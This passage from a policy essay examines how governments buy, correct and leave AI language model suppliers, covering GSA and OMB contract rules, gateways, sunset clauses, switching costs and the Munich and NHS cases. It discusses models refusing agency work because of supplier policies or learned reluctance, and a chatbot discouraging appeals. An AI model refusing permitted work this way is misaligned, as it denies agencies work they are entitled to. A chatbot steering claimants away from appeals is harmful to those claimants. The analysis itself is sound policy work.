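Both of GSA's 2026 drafts would have given agencies a stronger right. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the drafts would have barred a model from refusing work because of the contractor's own policies, but would not have required the contractor to retrain it. Such a rule would cover a filter that blocks questions about undeclared earnings, but not reluctance that the model learned in post-training.

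An agency can also lose authority by buying in a hurry. FEMA needed a tool to help communities plan for disasters and used an existing contract to meet its deadline. Officials told GAO that FEMA then couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award. For another tool, FEMA had not obtained the data rights it needed to share the model's results with state governments. GSA bought maintenance-tracking software that came with a chatbot it hadn't asked for. GSA's March draft would have let agencies and contractors rewrite the terms on portability and model changes for individual orders, so a busy office could have given them up in negotiations.

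#### Review dates, sunsets and appeals

A review date obliges someone to look at a system again. A sunset clause is stronger because permission to use the system ends on a set date unless someone renews it. OMB asks agencies to decide, where practicable, what would make them stop using an AI system, such as a change in cost or performance. Without a set date, however, applying those criteria depends on someone remembering to check.

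Sunset clauses work poorly once a service has become essential. If the benefits office has no staff left to answer the phone, the minister will renew the chatbot whatever the review found. The review has to come early enough for the office to buy and test a replacement. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that awarding a contract under the ordinary federal rules can take two years, so a review six months before the sunset would have little effect on whether the system is renewed.

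Claimants also need a way to prompt a correction to the system, because an appeal normally corrects only one decision. An office could restore 200 payments wrongly stopped for suspected fraud, one at a time, without changing the threshold that caused the errors. A rule could require the office to review the threshold whenever, for example, one appeal in five succeeds. Appeals are unlikely to reveal a chatbot that talks people out of appealing, so the office would also have to read a random sample of its conversations.

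### Something to change to

In *The Economics of Gateway Technologies and Network Evolution* (1988), Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn showed how a converter can loosen a technical lock-in. American cities in the 1880s had direct-current networks, but direct current was too expensive to send far. Alternating current travelled much further, but existing motors and trams couldn't use it. The rotary converter, which turned one kind of current into the other, let a company build a large alternating-current plant and keep its old local networks. Owners no longer had to scrap everything at once, and the industry moved to alternating current gradually.

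A gateway can do the same for a language model. In the claims system that calls a model at 30 points, each point would send its question to one shared interface, which passes it to whichever model the office has chosen and puts the answer into a fixed form. When the model changes, an engineer writes one new adapter, which turns "probably undeclared income" into "label 3". Staff still have to test all 30 points, but the engineer doesn't have to rework them.

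A gateway helps less if a cloud company owns it, because the office has then exchanged dependence on a model for dependence on that company. It also helps less if it preserves old choices. New York's electricity company still supplied direct current to some customers in 2007, because converters had made it tolerable to delay the switch to alternating current. An interface that accepts only five labels for a claimant's income will likewise force every future model to use those five, including a label for suspected fraud that nobody would choose today.

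A gateway needs programming access, which the first one-dollar deals reportedly left out. Without that access, an agency also has to type the cases it uses to test a system's values into a chat window by hand. Programming access therefore makes it easier to notice problems with those values as well as to switch to another system.

#### Second models and open weights

An office has a real alternative only if another model already has security approval and works with its files and staff. The office can arrange this by sending a twentieth of routine questions to a second model throughout the contract. It pays for two approvals and two sets of tests, but it learns every week how the answers differ. GSA's comparison platform, USAi, makes this easier for US agencies. GSA officials told GAO that they run a set of tests on the leading models over time, partly to find out whether new versions justify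 their often much higher prices. One senior official warned agencies against committing to the AI equivalents of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves, two search engines that Google displaced.

A second model may differ less from the first than it appears to. Computer Weekly reported in November 2026 that ten of eleven AI tools at the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, rely on American models. The Cabinet Office isn't necessarily locked in, since it might be able to exchange one American model for another within days. But the US government could affect both at once, through export orders or its rules on neutral models.

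Open weights let an office keep its own copy of a model, which is the firmest alternative. According to Will, GSA's clause doesn't require contractors to pass the rules on foreign control down to "fully open" models, whose makers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. This exception might cover Switzerland's Apertus, but not models with only their weights published, such as Alibaba's Qwen.

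The contractors' trade group PSC (2026) called the June draft's duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Someone who posts a model online may not know that an agency uses it. The final clause mostly resolves this complaint by extending duties only to subcontractors that handle government data.

### Paying for the change

Three recent sets of rules are meant to make it cheaper to leave a supplier. Only the EU's Data Act binds suppliers across a whole market, including when they serve private customers.

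| Rules | What they offer | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-22, for US agency contracts solicited or renewed from 30 September 2025 | Contract terms on moving data and models, handing over knowledge, and clear prices | Any money for switching; national security systems, intelligence agencies, and AI inside common commercial products |
| GSA's clause, from 19 October 2026 | Time to test a successor, the agency's own tests, and the right to suspend a model | A right to keep the old model; the cost of retraining staff |
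| EU Data Act, from 12 September 2025 | Exit from a cloud service after at most two months' notice, normally followed by a move within 30 days; no switching charges from 12 January 2027 | Retraining, retesting and early-termination penalties; the supplier's own model; some duties for custom-built services |

All three deal mainly with the supplier and do nothing about the old prompts, labels and thresholds that an agency carries into its next product. The GSA's March draft treated system prompts as government data and required exports that another system could fully reconstruct. A buyer should want this, but it makes old settings even easier to carry over.

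M-25-22 also has significant exclusions. It would not have covered Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, where ending its use took longest. It also excludes a word processor with an added AI writing assistant if the product has substantial other uses, even though the assistant may reach more civil servants than any chatbot the agency chose. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes GSA's clause as broader, covering document and productivity tools when a language model is a material feature.

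OMB also advises agencies to favour vendors that avoid minimum spending requirements, exclusive discounts and other incentives to concentrate purchases. The one-dollar chatbot deals that GSA accepted from several companies don't fit that advice very well. They came a few weeks before M-25-22 applied to new contracts.

If the government ends a contract because the contractor broke its terms, GSA's clause makes the contractor pay part of the decommissioning costs. Will reports that the clause limits this payment to 25 per cent of the affected order. The limit would be $100,000 on a $400,000 order, but about 12 cents on a 47-cent order for Gemini. An agency that pays very little for a chatbot can therefore recover very little, however much it has built around the product.

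When a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete the government's data and custom work, including fine-tuned models and indexes, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. This protects privacy, but it can also destroy the records needed to find out later whom a faulty system harmed. The transplant programmes used old laboratory results for this purpose. An agency that wants to keep such records or reuse its fine-tuned model must tell the contractor in writing before the contract ends.

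Agencies also struggle to predict what they will pay for AI, and officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed found its prices hard to understand. The Army turned down one proposal for targeting software that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in licence fees alone. It could still refuse because it had not yet built the vehicles around that software.

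#### Illustration: when a correction stops paying

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the benefits office wants a chatbot that explains appeals, but its supplier refuses to provide one, so the office would have to change models. The correction is worth $200,000 a year, mostly to claimants who would win their appeals, and the office counts five years of that benefit, or $1 million. Changing models costs $100,000 plus $150,000 for every system connected to the current model, and the office connects a new system every six months.

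The office could have built a gateway at the start for $200,000. Moving each connected system would then cost $50,000, nearly all of it for testing.

| Years since adoption | Connected systems | Cost of moving, no gateway | Gain from correcting | Cost of moving, with gateway | Gain from correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $400,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| 2 | 4 | $700,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
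| 3 | 6 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| 4 | 8 | $1,300,000 | −$300,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 9 | 18 | $2,800,000 | −$1,800,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

A gateway keeps correction worthwhile until the ninth year, whereas without one it stops being worthwhile after three years. If purchasing is slow, an office must decide earlier. An office that decides to leave at the end of year two and then takes two years to award a contract will have eight connected systems by the time it can move, and a correction that would have gained $300,000 will instead lose $300,000.

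The table leaves out the gateway's price because the office has already spent that money when it decides whether to correct. The price matters when the office decides whether to build a gateway. If the need for a correction arises in year four, an office with a gateway would gain $500,000 by correcting, while an office without one would not correct. The gateway is therefore worth its $200,000 only if the chance of needing that correction is above 40 per cent. A small office with two connected systems and a good supplier could sensibly do without one.

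The result also depends on whose losses the office counts. Suppose that under its budget rules it can count only a quarter of the benefit, because the rest goes to claimants. The correction is then worth $250,000 over five years. Without a gateway, it stops being worthwhile after six months, when the first system is connected. With a gateway, it remains worthwhile for only 18 months. Counting claimants' losses in full would do more to keep this correction possible than adding a gateway.

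### Three tests of leaving

Public bodies have more experience leaving office software and data platforms than language models. These cases show whether the measures work against supplier lock-in, though a word processor contains few choices about who gets a benefit.

Munich's council decided in 2003 to move the city's computers from Windows to Linux, a free operating system. By 2013 about 15,000 of them ran LiMux, the city's own version. The city calculated that it had saved more than €10 million compared with staying with Microsoft, but a study that Microsoft commissioned estimated that Linux cost far more than a Windows upgrade would have. In 2017 a different council majority voted to return to Windows, at a cost of roughly €50 million.

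Munich had the authority to leave Windows and a working alternative, but the change didn't last. Some departments had kept Windows for specialist programs, and staff had trouble exchanging documents with outsiders who used Microsoft's formats. Consultants who reviewed the city's computing in 2016 found that its fragmented organisation caused many of the problems staff complained about. People still benefited from following earlier adopters because of the software everybody else used, which the council couldn't change. Elected councillors also made the decision to return to Windows, so it wasn't simply a failure of correction.

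The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is attempting a similar move on a larger scale. It has moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email system to open-source software and is replacing Microsoft Office with LibreOffice. In December 2025 its digital ministry expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to make a one-off investment of €9 million that year. At that rate, the savings would cover the investment in about seven months. These figures don't include the hours staff lose learning the new programs. Opposition politicians also doubted that everyone could work properly with the replacements.

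By then the state had moved almost 80 per cent of its workplaces, not counting the tax administration. The rest depended on specialist programs that work only with Microsoft's products. Like the connected systems in the illustration, these programs have to be replaced or adapted one by one. Schleswig-Holstein has an advantage that Munich lacked, because browsers and open document formats now act as gateways for much of what an office does.

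In November 2023 NHS England awarded a group led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years for the Federated Data Platform, which connects hospitals' data on beds, operations and waiting lists. The contract has a break point in 2027, which offers a test of whether a contractual exit works in practice. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, has opposed Palantir's role, partly because of the company's work for armed forces and immigration authorities. That objection is to the supplier's values, so better software from Palantir wouldn't answer it.

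The break point allows ministers to leave the contract, but hospitals would still need another system. Leaving gets harder with each hospital that runs its operating lists on the platform, as it does for the benefits office with each connected system. Deciding to leave in 2027 would be much easier if NHS England had already moved a few hospitals' data to a rival product and measured how long it took. If it keeps Palantir without such a trial, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it wanted to stay or had to.

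### The costs of keeping options open

Gateways and second models use money that could be spent on other things. They can also make a service worse, because a shared interface usually supports only what all the models can do. If one model can read handwritten letters and the backup can't, the office either does without the feature or builds something that works with only one supplier. An agency that insists on portability terms and a month of tests may also give claimants a useful tool a year later than one that accepts a standard contract. For a chatbot that helps staff write emails, the full set of measures would be a waste.

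Making AI systems easy to correct also makes it easier for governments to remove safeguards. The ban on refusals in GSA's drafts would have helped the benefits office get straight answers about undeclared earnings, but also helped an official who wanted a list of claimants with foreign surnames. A new minister could rewrite the value cases so that a model passes only if it never mentions appeals. Making every change difficult would prevent this, but it would also have kept the race multiplier in transplant decisions. A supplier's reluctance is an unreliable safeguard because the government can replace the supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

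Claimants also have an interest in stability. If the chatbot tells someone in March that babysitting money doesn't count, they shouldn't face a fraud check in April because an official edited the prompt. People plan around rules, advisers learn them, and claimants in the same circumstances expect the same answer. Frequent small corrections can confuse people as much as one bad rule, especially when nobody announces them.

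### Easy changes and slow ones

These objections apply to some changes much more than to others. A reasonable approach is to ask what happens if a change is a mistake, and whether the people it harms could find out and object. Changes that are easy to undo can be made quickly, but those that take away people's ability to notice or contest a decision should be made slowly, whoever wants them.

| Change | Suggested pace | Condition |
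|---|---|---|
| Suspend a model, or return to the last tested version | Immediately | One named official can order it |
| Correct a factual error, or mention the hardship fund unasked | Within days | An entry in the decision record, and tests afterwards |
| Move to a new model or version | Weeks | Both versions run side by side on the value cases |
| Raise the fraud cutoff, so that fewer honest claimants lose payments | Weeks | A published estimate of the extra fraud |
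| Lower the cutoff, so that more claimants lose payments | Months | Published reasons, notice to claimants, and no effect on earlier claims |
| Remove appeal information, human review or the records themselves | Months to years | Approval from outside the office, normally by the legislature |

This scheme treats wrongly stopping a payment as worse than wrongly making one, which is itself a value choice. A legislature that cares more about fraud could reverse the fourth and fifth rows. The last row is easier to defend to both sides, because a government that removes the records and appeals also deprives its successors of the means to find its mistakes.

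The value cases need similar protection. Officials should be able to add a case at any time, but deleting one should require a published reason, and the office should keep the old results. Otherwise the test will drift towards whatever the current model does well. The slow changes need review dates too, because a safeguard can outlive its purpose. For example, requiring a person to read every chatbot answer might be sensible in the first year but only delay payments by the tenth. A safeguard should stay in force until its review is complete, so that a government can't remove it by missing a deadline.
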